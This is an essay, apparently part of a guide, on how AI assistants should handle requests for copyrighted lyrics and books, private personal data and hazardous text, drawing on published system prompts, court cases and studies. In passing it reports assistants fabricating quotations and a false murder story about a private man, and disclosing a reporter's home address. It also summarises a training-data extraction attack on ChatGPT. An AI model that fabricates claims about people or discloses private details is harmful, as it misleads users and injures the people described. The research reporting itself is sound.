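The date exception allows song lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Anthropic's examples are a Shakespeare sonnet, a Keats ode and the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria. The libretto's language matters because a later translation can have its own copyright. Claude must judge the work's date from its own knowledge, not the user's claim, and decline when unsure.

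A cut-off date is easy to apply, but this one has several problems:

- US copyright in works of this age lasts 95 years from publication, so works published in 1929 and 1930 were already in the public domain when the prompt came out;
- T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* (1922) passes Anthropic's test, but it remains protected in the EU and the UK until the end of 2035 because Eliot died in 1965;
- the exception mentions only lyrics and poems, although the ban includes books and articles. Taken literally, Claude may recite Keats but not a page of Jane Austen.

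Claude may well read the exception more broadly and quote Austen, but a developer who copies the paragraph should fix the wording and move the cut-off forward every January.

The paragraph that sets the rule on repeated requests also tells Claude to offer to describe or analyse the work instead. This gives the user something useful, as the summary does in the Model Spec.

A longer paragraph on images follows, in which Claude has to judge a request by the finished picture as a whole, not by the names the user mentions. The same principle would improve many text rules, because a user can describe a song without giving its title. When Claude declines to draw something, it names the work once and does not list the features it is leaving out, since such a list would help someone recreate the work.

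The image paragraph also includes an example in which a parent asks for a banner with a fast blue hedgehog and receives a skateboarding axolotl instead. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) tried the same request and got an almost identical reply, including the axolotl. The model had clearly used the example, but repeating it shows little about how the model would treat a character that isn't in the prompt.

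### Earlier, later and parallel prompts

The previous model's prompt, dated 9 June 2026 in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), has no copyright paragraph. Its only sign of a copyright control is the name of a reminder that Anthropic may send the model when a classifier detects a problem. Anthropic therefore added the whole rule within twelve weeks.

Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence, because the new prompt appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic. His inference is reasonable, though Anthropic had already agreed in the earlier music publishers' case to keep guardrails against reproducing lyrics. The missing paragraph doesn't prove that Fable 5 recited songs freely, since post-training or an output filter may have prevented it.

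Anthropic also did not add the paragraph to every model's prompt. The Opus 5 prompts of 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026 omit it and tell Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". A request for a song's chorus would hardly meet that standard. If Opus 5 declines to recite a lyric, the reason must be its training or other controls.

Anthropic released the next model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It published a system prompt for Fable 5.2 the same day, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). Anyone reusing the September paragraph should first compare it with that prompt.

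The published text is also incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the prompt did not mention, the model described extra instructions that are added when certain features are switched on, including guidelines for web search and citations. Willison concluded that Anthropic had not published crucial parts of the prompt. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic itself presents the published text as the core system prompt, which suggests that there are other parts. Those parts could well include rules on quoting fetched articles.

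A system prompt also applies only to the product that uses it. Businesses that build on Claude through Anthropic's developer platform write their own system prompts, so the copyright paragraph does not cover their products. The EU's code of practice calls for safeguards in both kinds of product, so a company also needs to train the behaviour into the model or filter the output.

### A fixed limit or a judgment

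The table applies the two rules, as written, to six requests. Real models may behave differently.

| Request | Model Spec | Fable 5.1 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full lyrics of a song from 1995 | Decline and offer a summary | Decline and offer to describe or analyse it |
| Two lines of that song, for an essay on its imagery | Quote them | Decline |
| A Keats ode | Recite it | Recite it |
| A poem from 1930, public domain in the US | Recite it | Decline |
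| A page of *Pride and Prejudice* | Recite it | Unclear, since the exception names only lyrics and poems |
| Translation of an article the user pasted in | Translate it | Not covered |

A fixed limit lets trainers label examples consistently and auditors count leaks, and it prevents users from getting an exception by inventing a purpose. A company can describe the limit to a court or regulator in one sentence. When the model's recall is partial, a low limit also leaves less room for invented lines.

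Using judgment is closer to the law than applying a length limit, because the law considers purpose and importance as well as length. A model that considers purpose can give a student two lines of a song and decline to give the same student the whole song, but it has to infer the purpose from a conversation that the user controls. Two versions of a model may also decide the same request differently, and it would be hard to tell which is wrong.

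Anthropic's engineers have found that the newest Claude models need fewer instructions in coding work. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt for its coding tool, Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar as saying that examples tend to constrain these models and that the company now prefers to steer them through context instead of hard rules.

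Less than six weeks after announcing that cut, Anthropic added the long copyright paragraph to the Fable 5.1 prompt. The two decisions are compatible. In coding, the user and the company usually want the same result, so a capable model can work out the details. But a user who asks for a full lyric wants something the company has to withhold, and can use vague guidance to argue for it.

The better design for most general assistants combines a firm limit on the amount quoted with the model's judgment about whether a shorter quotation serves the user's purpose. The limit handles whole songs and chapters, where mistakes are serious and users have a reason to pressure the model. A limit of zero is easier to defend for a company facing several lawsuits over lyrics, but other developers have less reason to accept a rule that hinders teachers, critics and students.

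### What a usable rule has to state

Each published rule leaves gaps that the model must fill by guessing. A rule that trainers and auditors can apply needs to settle five points:

- source: whether the rule covers recalled text, fetched text and text the user pasted in, and what the model may do with each;
- status: how the model decides whether a work is protected, which country's law it follows, and what it does when it doesn't know;
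- amount: the quotation limit, whether the model counts it per reply or per conversation, and whether a lower limit applies to short works such as songs;
- exceptions: which works and uses are exempt, and who can grant an exemption, since a user's claim to hold a licence is weaker evidence than an instruction from the business running the product;
- conduct after a refusal: what the model offers instead, which later requests the refusal also covers, and how the model corrects a mistake.

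All five fit into a paragraph about as long as Anthropic's. A developer could start from wording like this and fill in the limits:

> Quote no more than [number] words from any one protected work in a conversation, or [number] from a song or short poem, whether you recall the text or fetch it. Near-verbatim wording and translations count towards the limit. These limits do not apply to works in the public domain in the user's country, or to works the system prompt lists as licensed. You may edit, translate or summarise text the user has pasted in, but do not continue it from memory beyond the limit. Judge a work's status from its author and date, and apply the limit if you are unsure. If a request goes over the limit, say so briefly and offer a summary, an analysis or a short quotation. Apply the same limit if the user rewords the request, but answer in full if you learn from a reliable source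 that the work is exempt.

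## Answering a request for copyrighted text: refuse, summarise or quote in part

A written rule sets the limits, but a model still has to work out which of them applies to a particular message. Someone who asks for "the second verse" may mean a hymn from 1890, a hit from 1990 or a poem they pasted in a minute ago. Four questions settle most requests:

1. Is the text supplied or recalled? If the user pasted it in, the model can usually edit, translate or summarise it without going further.
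2. Is the work protected in the user's country? If it isn't, the quotation limit doesn't apply.
3. How much of the work does the user want, and what for? The answer decides between a refusal, a summary and a short quotation.
4. How sure is the model of the wording? This matters for every recalled text, including works in the public domain.

OpenAI lets its models transform restricted material only if the user has included it directly. A title or link doesn't count, so a model can't use one to look up the rest. When a tool fetches the text, the model has the exact wording but still has to consider the work's copyright status and how much of it to reproduce.

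The user's purpose is usually clear from the request, as when a student wants two lines about the sea for an essay on imagery. If it isn't, asking the user rarely helps, because the model can't check the answer. In its rule on illicit requests, OpenAI tells models not to decide whether to refuse by asking about the user's intent, and the same approach works for copyright.

Many people need less text than they ask for. A user who asks for the lyrics of "that song about a lighthouse" may only be trying to find its title.

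### Misjudging whether a work is protected

Under the 95-year US term for older works, anything published in the year N − 96 or earlier is in the public domain in year N. In 2026 this covers works published through 1930, and from 1 January 2027 it covers works published through 1931.

Software can calculate the cut-off year and insert it into the system prompt, so that it doesn't become outdated like the fixed 1929 cut-off in Anthropic's September prompt. Even a correct cut-off misses many American books published between 1931 and 1963 that are in the public domain because their owners never renewed the copyright. The publication date alone doesn't show which books these are.

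An outdated cut-off makes a model too strict, but a model can also quote copyrighted text by mistake when an old work has a modern translation or edition. Homer's *Odyssey* is in the public domain everywhere, but Emily Wilson's 2017 English translation is still in copyright. A model asked for the opening in English may reproduce a recent translation without identifying it. It is safer to name an old one, such as Samuel Butler's from 1900, and quote that.

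Emily Dickinson's poems are a harder case because two versions of the same poem can differ in copyright status, and a model may mix them. She died in 1886, and her first editors altered her punctuation and some of her words. Harvard University Press claims copyright in the text that Thomas H. Johnson restored for his 1955 edition. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for images, where a studio's modern redesign of a public domain work is still protected.

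### How models respond to copyright notices

A copyright notice is one sign that a text is protected. In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, act on such notices. Their dataset has 50,000 pairs of a request and protected material, such as a book excerpt, a news article, lyrics or code documentation. The requests were to repeat the text, copy out parts of it, paraphrase it or translate it.

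Some of the material had no copyright notice. The rest had either a general "All rights reserved" or the work's original notice, placed in the image or the accompanying text. GPT-4 classified each reply as a refusal or not, and human annotators agreed with 99% of its labels in a sample of 300.

The table shows refusal rates for the four commercial models. The last column gives the average when the original notice was in the text.

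| Model | Repeat | Copy out parts | Paraphrase | Translate | Average, no notice | Average, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.7% | 52.8% | 7.8% | 95.4% | 61.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.3% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 11.8% | 22.2% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.9% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 3.6% |

The notice made the largest difference to Claude 3.7, which still complied with most requests. Its placement also mattered, as GPT-4o's average stayed at about 62% when the same notice was in the image. The other eight models, whose weights are public, averaged between 2.5% and 7.3% without a notice and stayed below 10% with any kind of notice. All 12 models are old by the standards of late 2026.

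Xu and colleagues count a refusal to translate or repeat the material as correct, even when the user supplied it. Under OpenAI's rule for supplied text, GPT-4o's 95% score on translation would come mostly from wrongful refusals. The scoring makes more sense for pages that a tool has fetched. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a notice changes a model's behaviour than of whether the behaviour is right.

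A copyright notice is also weak evidence of a work's status. US law stopped requiring one in 1989, so a text without one may still be under copyright. A new edition of a Jane Austen novel may carry a notice that covers only the introduction.

Xu and colleagues also built CopyGuard, a separate program that looks for a copyright notice, searches the web for the work's status if it finds none, and warns the model when the request is risky. When there was no notice, CopyGuard raised average refusal rates to between 49% and 80%, depending on the model. It caused no refusals when users asked for a summary, a comment or the author's name. The web search is the most useful part of the design because it doesn't depend on the model's memory of publication dates.

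### Refusing and offering something else

Refusal suits a request for a whole protected work or a long part of one. It keeps the model from reproducing protected text and from giving the user lines it may have invented. But the user gets none of the original wording, which is a loss if the model has wrongly judged the work to be protected.

A good refusal gives the true reason in a sentence. A model that has memorised a lyric shouldn't say that it doesn't know the words, because that is false and another user may later get the chorus from it. It should also identify the song by title and artist, without quoting the opening line.

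In OpenAI's lyrics example, the model refuses and only asks whether the user would like an analysis of the key themes. Including two sentences about the themes in the same reply would be more helpful. The alternative should also fit the user's need. Someone who wants to sing the song needs a licensed lyrics service rather than an analysis.

### Summarising without retelling

A summary gives the user the content of a work without its wording, and the content is often all they need from a news article or a textbook. Summarising fiction or songs carries a higher risk of infringement, because copyright can protect the plot and characters as well as the words.

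In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein applied this principle to ChatGPT. Authors suing OpenAI had submitted two ChatGPT outputs, a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's note on the ruling, *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the judge held that a reasonable jury could find both substantially similar to Martin's work. The summary conveyed the book's "overall tone and feel" by repeating its plot, characters and themes.

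Judge Stein contrasted it with summaries of *New York Times* articles in a related case. Those summaries restated facts and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. A novel contains fewer unprotected facts, so a summary of one needs to leave out more.

The ruling only let the authors' claim proceed, and the judge expressly left fair use open. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* argues that a summary shouldn't raise a copyright question at all, since a defendant may have to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to win on fair use. That is a fair objection to treating every plot summary as suspect, because people have long published study guides and reviews. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Judge Stein had not yet decided the main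 fair use question and had just accepted 56 briefs from outside parties.

An output labelled a summary can still copy the source text. In the Cohere case, 25 of the publishers' 75 examples mixed word-for-word copying with close paraphrase, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025). Cohere argued that its model had put facts into new sentences, but the judge pointed to whole paragraphs copied from the articles.

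A summary turns into a close paraphrase gradually. The warning signs are that it:

- follows the original scene by scene or sentence by sentence;
- keeps the dialogue, images or distinctive phrases;
- is so long that few readers would still need the original.

A 180-word paraphrase of a 200-word lyric has all these problems even if it shares no phrase with the song, while a two-sentence description of what the song is about has none. For a novel, a summary organised around a theme or the user's question is safer than retelling the plot in order.

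A model asked to reword a passage it has seen many times in training may still drift back towards the original wording. Wei and colleagues inserted one of two paraphrases of the same sentence into the training data, and models began to prefer the inserted version after as few as four copies. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of texts, can have a stronger effect. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on public domain works in English and Dutch reproduced the training passages almost exactly. A model fine-tuned to imitate a living novelist's style could therefore reproduce passages from the novels.

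A test that counts matching words misses most copying of plots and characters. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure such copying in *CopyBench*. They gave models the opening of a story based on an event in one of 118 protected novels and asked for an original continuation. A continuation counted as copying events if it shared more than five of the novel's key events (about 19 on average), and as copying characters if it used more than three of the novel's character names that weren't in the prompt. In a separate test, they gave models 200 words of a passage from one of 16 books and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 words nearly verbatim.

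| Model | Near-verbatim text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, before post-training | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, after post-training | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, before post-training | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, after post-training | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters, so ranking the two models by copied wording alone would give the wrong order for copied plot. Mixtral copied more events after post-training, but the increase was only about 12 stories in 1,770. The event count is also noisy, as human annotators who checked a sample confirmed only 68% of the events that the software had flagged.

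These models are now outdated, and CopyBench tests story writing, not summaries. A good plot summary must share events with the book, so counting shared events would flag it as copying. Later work suggests that non-literal copying remains hard to detect. *ISACL* (2025) describes a detector that uses a model's internal states to predict whether its output will copy a protected text. The detector was less accurate for paraphrased copying than for literal copying.

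### Quoting, and adding up the quotations

A short quotation gives a user the exact words, which a critic or student may need as evidence. The model should put them in quotation marks and name the author and the work. Attribution helps readers, but it doesn't make a long extract lawful. Chen and colleagues point out that copying long passages with proper attribution may infringe copyright even though it isn't plagiarism.

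A limit on each reply doesn't control the total. Suppose a rule allows 15 words of a song per reply, and a user asks for the first line, then the next, and so on. After twelve replies the user has:

12 × 15 = 180 words

Suppose the song has 300 words as sung, including a 40-word chorus that appears three times. Without the two repeats, the lyric has 300 − (2 × 40) = 220 words. The user now has about 82% of it, even though every reply complied with the rule.

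Counting the words quoted from the work over the whole conversation prevents this. Each new line should count towards the limit, but repeating a line already quoted should not. Models don't always count reliably over a long conversation, which is a reason to have software outside the model keep the total.

A new conversation resets the count, so twelve conversations that each quote 15 words still produce the same 180 words. A company can count by account instead, though users can open more accounts. It can also fix which lines of a work the model may quote, so that asking again produces nothing new. Google's permanently blocked snippets worked similarly. But a student writing about the last verse may then be offered only a line from the first.

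Some legitimate work, such as a line-by-line discussion of a poem, needs more text than any small quotation limit allows. The user can paste in the poem, so that the model has reliable wording to work from and doesn't need to recall it.

### Getting the words wrong

A quotation is useful only if it is accurate, and models often misquote. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news.

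EBU and BBC journalists found significant errors in the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. The rate was 4% for Copilot, which quoted least, and 20% for Gemini. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham refuse workers, Perplexity made up two quotations and rewrote a third, which it attributed to a union leader. ChatGPT quoted a Ukrainian minister correctly but attributed her words to President Zelensky.

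The study tested free versions of the assistants from May and June 2025, and newer models may do better. The assistants could search the web, and they cited sources for their answers, so the study doesn't measure recall from training. A model that quotes from memory has no source to copy from, so it is unlikely to do better.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied how a model recalls citations from memory, using a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its details appeared in training data. The model recalled titles and first authors most easily. It needed far more repetition to learn journal names and numbers, and it hardly learned publication years at all. It reproduced whole records almost word for word only above about 1,200 citations, and it sometimes merged papers with similar titles. Models probably recall quotations in the same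 way, remembering the speaker and the famous half of the sentence better than the rest.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models without web search named a real, indexed paper in just over 40% of responses. Most of the references they invented were not already circulating in the literature, so a list of known fakes would catch few of them.

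The invented articles in the Cohere case are a longer version of the same error. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), the model often made them up when users asked for a particular article while retrieval of outside documents was off. This is worse for the user than a refusal because the invented article looks like the real one.

What a model should do depends on how well it knows the text:

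- if it is confident of the exact words, it can quote them with the source;
- if it knows the meaning but not the wording, it can paraphrase without quotation marks and say that the wording isn't exact;
- if it has no real basis for an answer, it should say so and name a place to find the text.

Anthropic's September prompt has a general version of this rule. Claude should say when it cannot verify a specific fact, name or web address, and should say it doesn't know rather than guess. Few assistants in the broadcasters' study were this cautious. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and EBU and BBC evaluators complained about how confidently the assistants presented wrong answers.

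A model's confidence is an imperfect guide, so a search is better when one is available. Software can then check that every quoted string appears on the fetched page, which would have caught the invented quotations about the Birmingham strike. Without a search, the model can point to the publisher, a library or a licensed lyrics service, which have the complete and correct text. Licensed services also pay the rights owner. Naming a service is safer than giving a web address from memory, because the model may invent the address.

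### Six requests

The answers below assume a rule that allows short quotations. Some of the good answers would break a rule that allows none, like the one in Anthropic's September prompt.

Suppose a user asks for the full lyrics of a song from 1995. A good answer says in one sentence that the lyrics are under copyright, describes the song's story and mood in two more, and suggests a licensed lyrics service or the artist's own site. It would be bad to recite the first verse "to get you started" or to paraphrase the song verse by verse. Only refusing avoids reproducing the lyrics but doesn't help the user.

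The next user wants the famous opening sentence of a 1980s novel for a wedding speech. The model should quote it and give the author and title. Refusing would withhold a sentence that appears in many reviews. If the model is unsure of a word, it should say so, since the guests may know the book, and it shouldn't put an approximate version in quotation marks. It also shouldn't continue into the second paragraph.

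T. S. Eliot's "The Hollow Men" was first published in 1925, so, like *The Waste Land*, it is in the public domain in the United States but still protected in the UK. If the system prompt places the user in Chicago and the model is sure of the text, it should recite the whole poem. If the user is in London, it should quote a few lines and offer to discuss the rest. If the model doesn't know the country, it can apply the quotation limit and explain why. Wherever the user is, the model should not refuse to quote even a single line, or fill a gap in its memory with new lines in Eliot's style.

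Another user pastes in a news article in Spanish and asks for an English translation. The model should translate all of it, including any copyright notice at the bottom. Refusing because of the notice would be wrong, and a summary would not be what the user asked for. If the pasted text stops mid-sentence, perhaps because of a paywall, the translation should stop there too. The model can point out that the article seems incomplete, but it shouldn't add an ending from memory or make one up.

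Suppose a teacher asks for the third chapter of a recent novel to hand out to a class. Schools in many countries may copy parts of books they own under a licence or an exception, but that doesn't make a chatbot's recalled version lawful or accurate. The model should decline to produce the chapter, suggest copying it from the school's own book under whatever licence the school holds, and provide a short summary with discussion questions. It can write better questions if the teacher pastes in a passage. It should not recite the chapter just because the request mentions a class, or retell it over several pages with all the dialogue.

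The last user is publishing software and asks for the full text of the MIT License, a short open-source licence. The model should give every word, with the year and the owner's name filled in, because even one changed word could alter the legal terms. A summary can't serve as the licence, and refusing because the text contains a copyright line would misunderstand what a licence is for. The GNU General Public License is much longer, and the Free Software Foundation lets anyone copy it word for word but not change it, so the model should fetch the official file or tell the user where to download it.

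## Answering a request for private or hazardous text

A model that declines to recite a song can still describe it, but a description of private or hazardous text often discloses what the model should withhold. A one-line summary of a medical record reveals the diagnosis, perhaps more clearly than the record itself. A paraphrase of a dangerous procedure can still be followed if it keeps the steps and quantities.

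Mistakes in private or hazardous text also do more damage than a misquoted lyric, which is usually just a nuisance. A misquoted court record can link an innocent person to a crime, and an error in a hazardous procedure can injure someone who tries it.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts sensitive personal data and information hazards in one category, restricted content. OpenAI's models may not generate such content unless they are transforming text the user supplied. Writing restricted content in another language or in code counts as generating it.

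OpenAI revised the document a year later. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is organised around five values, including minimising harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He noticed, however, that OpenAI's explanation of its highest-level rules now emphasises "exposing private personal information" and puts less weight on physical harm, which he considers a mistake.

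### An office number and a personal number

The 2025 privacy rule forbids models from sharing private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. Public figures get less protection, and a model should share information about them that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user in Toronto who asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI counts a refusal as an error. When the user says they meant the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer to help them contact the mayor through official channels.

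In another example, a user who wants a business partnership with a company called Acme asks for every employee's email address, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details, even if they have leaked online, and suggest a better way to approach the company. A bare refusal is wrong here too, and so is a plan to collect names from professional networking sites and guess the email addresses. But the model can list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, because agents publish those details to attract customers.

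The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known account of why the same kind of fact can be private in one case and not in another. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that information carries the norms of the setting in which people share it, and that a violation of privacy is a flow of information that breaks those norms. A full description of a flow names five things:

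- the person the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or by law.

A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist if treatment requires it. A doctor who tells the patient's employer gives the same information to the wrong recipient and breaks the terms on which the patient shared it. On this account, the fact that information is already online doesn't settle whether a model may repeat it, because a reply moves the information to a new recipient in a new setting.

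Courts have reasoned in a similar way. In *Department of Justice v Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a person's criminal history from journalists, although many of the entries were public in courthouses around the country. The Court distinguished scattered records from a single compiled file. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even if the page itself lawfully stays online. A chatbot compiles information in a similar way when it assembles a profile from a dozen minor sources.

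Nissenbaum's theory is easier to apply when the recipient of the information is known. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) tests assistants that fill in forms for a user, where both the recipient and the purpose are known. It uses invented people and forms, and takes its norms from a study of real users. A general chatbot has much less context and can't tell whether someone asking for an address is an old friend or a violent former partner, so the sensible default is to share only what would be appropriate to tell a stranger.

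That default doesn't suit every product. A hospital, for example, may want a model to read a patient's record to the nurse treating them. OpenAI placed the privacy rule at root level, where no business can switch it off, so the hospital has to rely on OpenAI's statement that privacy depends partly on context. A developer writing its own rule should say explicitly that an authorised system may show records to staff entitled to see them.

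### What models remember about people

Carlini et al. first demonstrated in practice that training data can be extracted from a language model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They examined 1,800 candidate passages generated by GPT-2, and Rijo reports that more than 600 were word-for-word training text. Some contained names, phone numbers and addresses of private individuals. A few of the passages each appeared in only one training document, so a person's details can be at risk even if they haven't been widely copied.

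Chatbots can also reproduce their training text, though many people expected them to be safer than completion models such as GPT-2. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees. Their attack made ChatGPT emit training text at 150 times its normal rate, and about 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information.

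More recent work shows that deleting one person's data can change what else a model memorises. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar and colleagues (2025) added or removed personal details in the training data and then tested what the models could recall. Adding some people's details increased the memorisation of other people's by as much as 7.5 times. Removing memorised details and retraining could cause the new model to memorise other details that the earlier model had not. A developer that retrains after a deletion request therefore needs to test for newly memorised details as well as the deleted record.

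A test that looks for matching strings would also miss a model that outputs someone's employer and birthplace in new words. In the Hubble experiments, models produced biographical facts that had appeared in their training data only in paraphrase.

Developers can limit memorisation during training with differential privacy, which restricts how much any one piece of data can change the finished model. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one training sequence, a training procedure M must satisfy

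Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible models. A small ε means that the presence or absence of the sequence makes little difference. Google used this method for VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights released in 2025, with ε at most 2 and sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation in its tests. The cost was quality, which Google compared to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee also covers one sequence at a time, so it weakens for an address that appears in hundreds of documents.

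By 2026 many chatbots could search the web, so a model that disclosed private information had not necessarily memorised it. Matt Novak, a reporter for Gizmodo, asked several chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave out his number and address. Claude refused, even when told that Novak had shared the number before and the user had forgotten it. Gemini also refused, but suggested two email addresses that Novak had listed publicly. Perplexity withheld the number and masked an email address, but gave out his username on the messaging service Signal.

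One reporter's test can't show how often this happens, but it shows why a rule based on the type of data is too crude. Journalists often publish a Signal username so that sources can reach them, and sharing a published username is much like sharing the mayor's office number. Sharing Novak's home address is different, no matter where ChatGPT found it.

People may also ask for their own details, as Novak did in the test. Grok was the only chatbot to detect this. Detecting it doesn't help much, because anyone can type a name and claim to be that person. Someone who wants to know what a company holds about them should make a formal request to the company, which can check their identity.

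Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva are studying how people can use chatbots to find information about individuals. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab announced press coverage of their project in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

### False details and the right to correct them

Partial recall is especially harmful when the text is about a person. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no public profile. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. These details made the invented crime look as if the model had recalled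 it from a record.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, true or false. Companies that process such information must keep it accurate, and people can ask them to correct or erase it. noyb argues that warning users that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't satisfy the accuracy rule.

An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, shows why correction is difficult. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all answers about the person. A developer can't look up a birth date in a model's weights and edit it as it would in a customer database.

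American defamation law gives people less protection against such errors than the GDPR does. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe the claim, and Walters could not show any loss. A GDPR complaint about accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the statement.

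Regulators disagree on whether a model contains personal data, much as the courts in Munich and London disagreed on whether it contains copies. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because its weights hold only fragments with no link to a particular person. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took the stricter view that a developer can call a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The extraction results make that hard to show for a large model trained on the open web.

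A model should therefore not write a biography of a private person from memory. If it searches, it should check that the pages are about the right person and cite them, as OpenAI recommends for any personal data. Citations solve only the accuracy problem, because giving out someone's correct home address is still a disclosure even with a link to the source.

### Confirming or denying a guess

A model can disclose a fact without stating it. Suppose a user knows all but the last four digits of someone's phone number. There are 10,000 possibilities, and each truthful answer to a question such as "Is it above 5,000?" halves them. Because

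2¹³ = 8,192 and 2¹⁴ = 16,384,

Fourteen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the number, and six are enough to find a house on a street of 64 homes. There are often even fewer possible diagnoses, and one "yes" can reveal the right one.

A model can also reveal private information by denying wrong guesses. If it says "no" to wrong guesses and "I can't discuss that" to right ones, the user can tell from a refusal that the guess was right. The model has to give the same reply whether the guess is right, wrong or unknown to it. Government agencies do this by neither confirming nor denying that a record exists, and a model can do the same. For example, it can say "I don't give out or confirm health information about private individuals" instead of "I can't share her psychiatric records", which implies that the records exist.

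This conflicts with the need to correct falsehoods. If a user repeats a rumour that a neighbour is a convicted sex offender, a model that won't comment may appear to support it. The model can say that it has no reliable basis for the claim and that the user shouldn't treat it as true, provided it says this about every such rumour. But if a user asks about a well-documented public matter, such as whether a minister resigned over a tax offence, the model should answer and cite the reporting.

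Confirming details is also a risk with hazardous text. A user may paste in a procedure and ask which step is wrong. OpenAI's models may transform text that a user supplies, but they may not fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for harm. Similarly, Anthropic doesn't allow Claude to define or confirm coded terms that people use to trade child abuse material, even while refusing, because knowing which terms are current helps someone find the material.

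### Hazardous text has no historical exception

Under OpenAI's rule on information hazards, a model must not provide detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. This includes any step towards making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rule is at root level, and OpenAI says it has no exception for informational or historical questions.

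A historical purpose doesn't make hazardous text less dangerous. A wartime manual may be in the public domain and interest historians, but a reader can follow its instructions regardless of why the model recited them. A model that would recite an old poem in full because its copyright has expired can't apply the same reasoning to the manual.

The model can still discuss the subject. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out instructions, calculations and strategic insights that would add to the risk. It can explain who wrote a weapons manual, how an army used it and what happened to the people it harmed. If someone asks whether the US government regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen, the model should simply say yes.

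A user's stated purpose can justify withholding information the model would otherwise give, but no purpose, including genuine research, justifies giving restricted detail. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given radius. The model should do the calculation, since it is school geometry and mentioning a bomb doesn't show bad intent. If the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives to build it, the model should refuse the same calculation.

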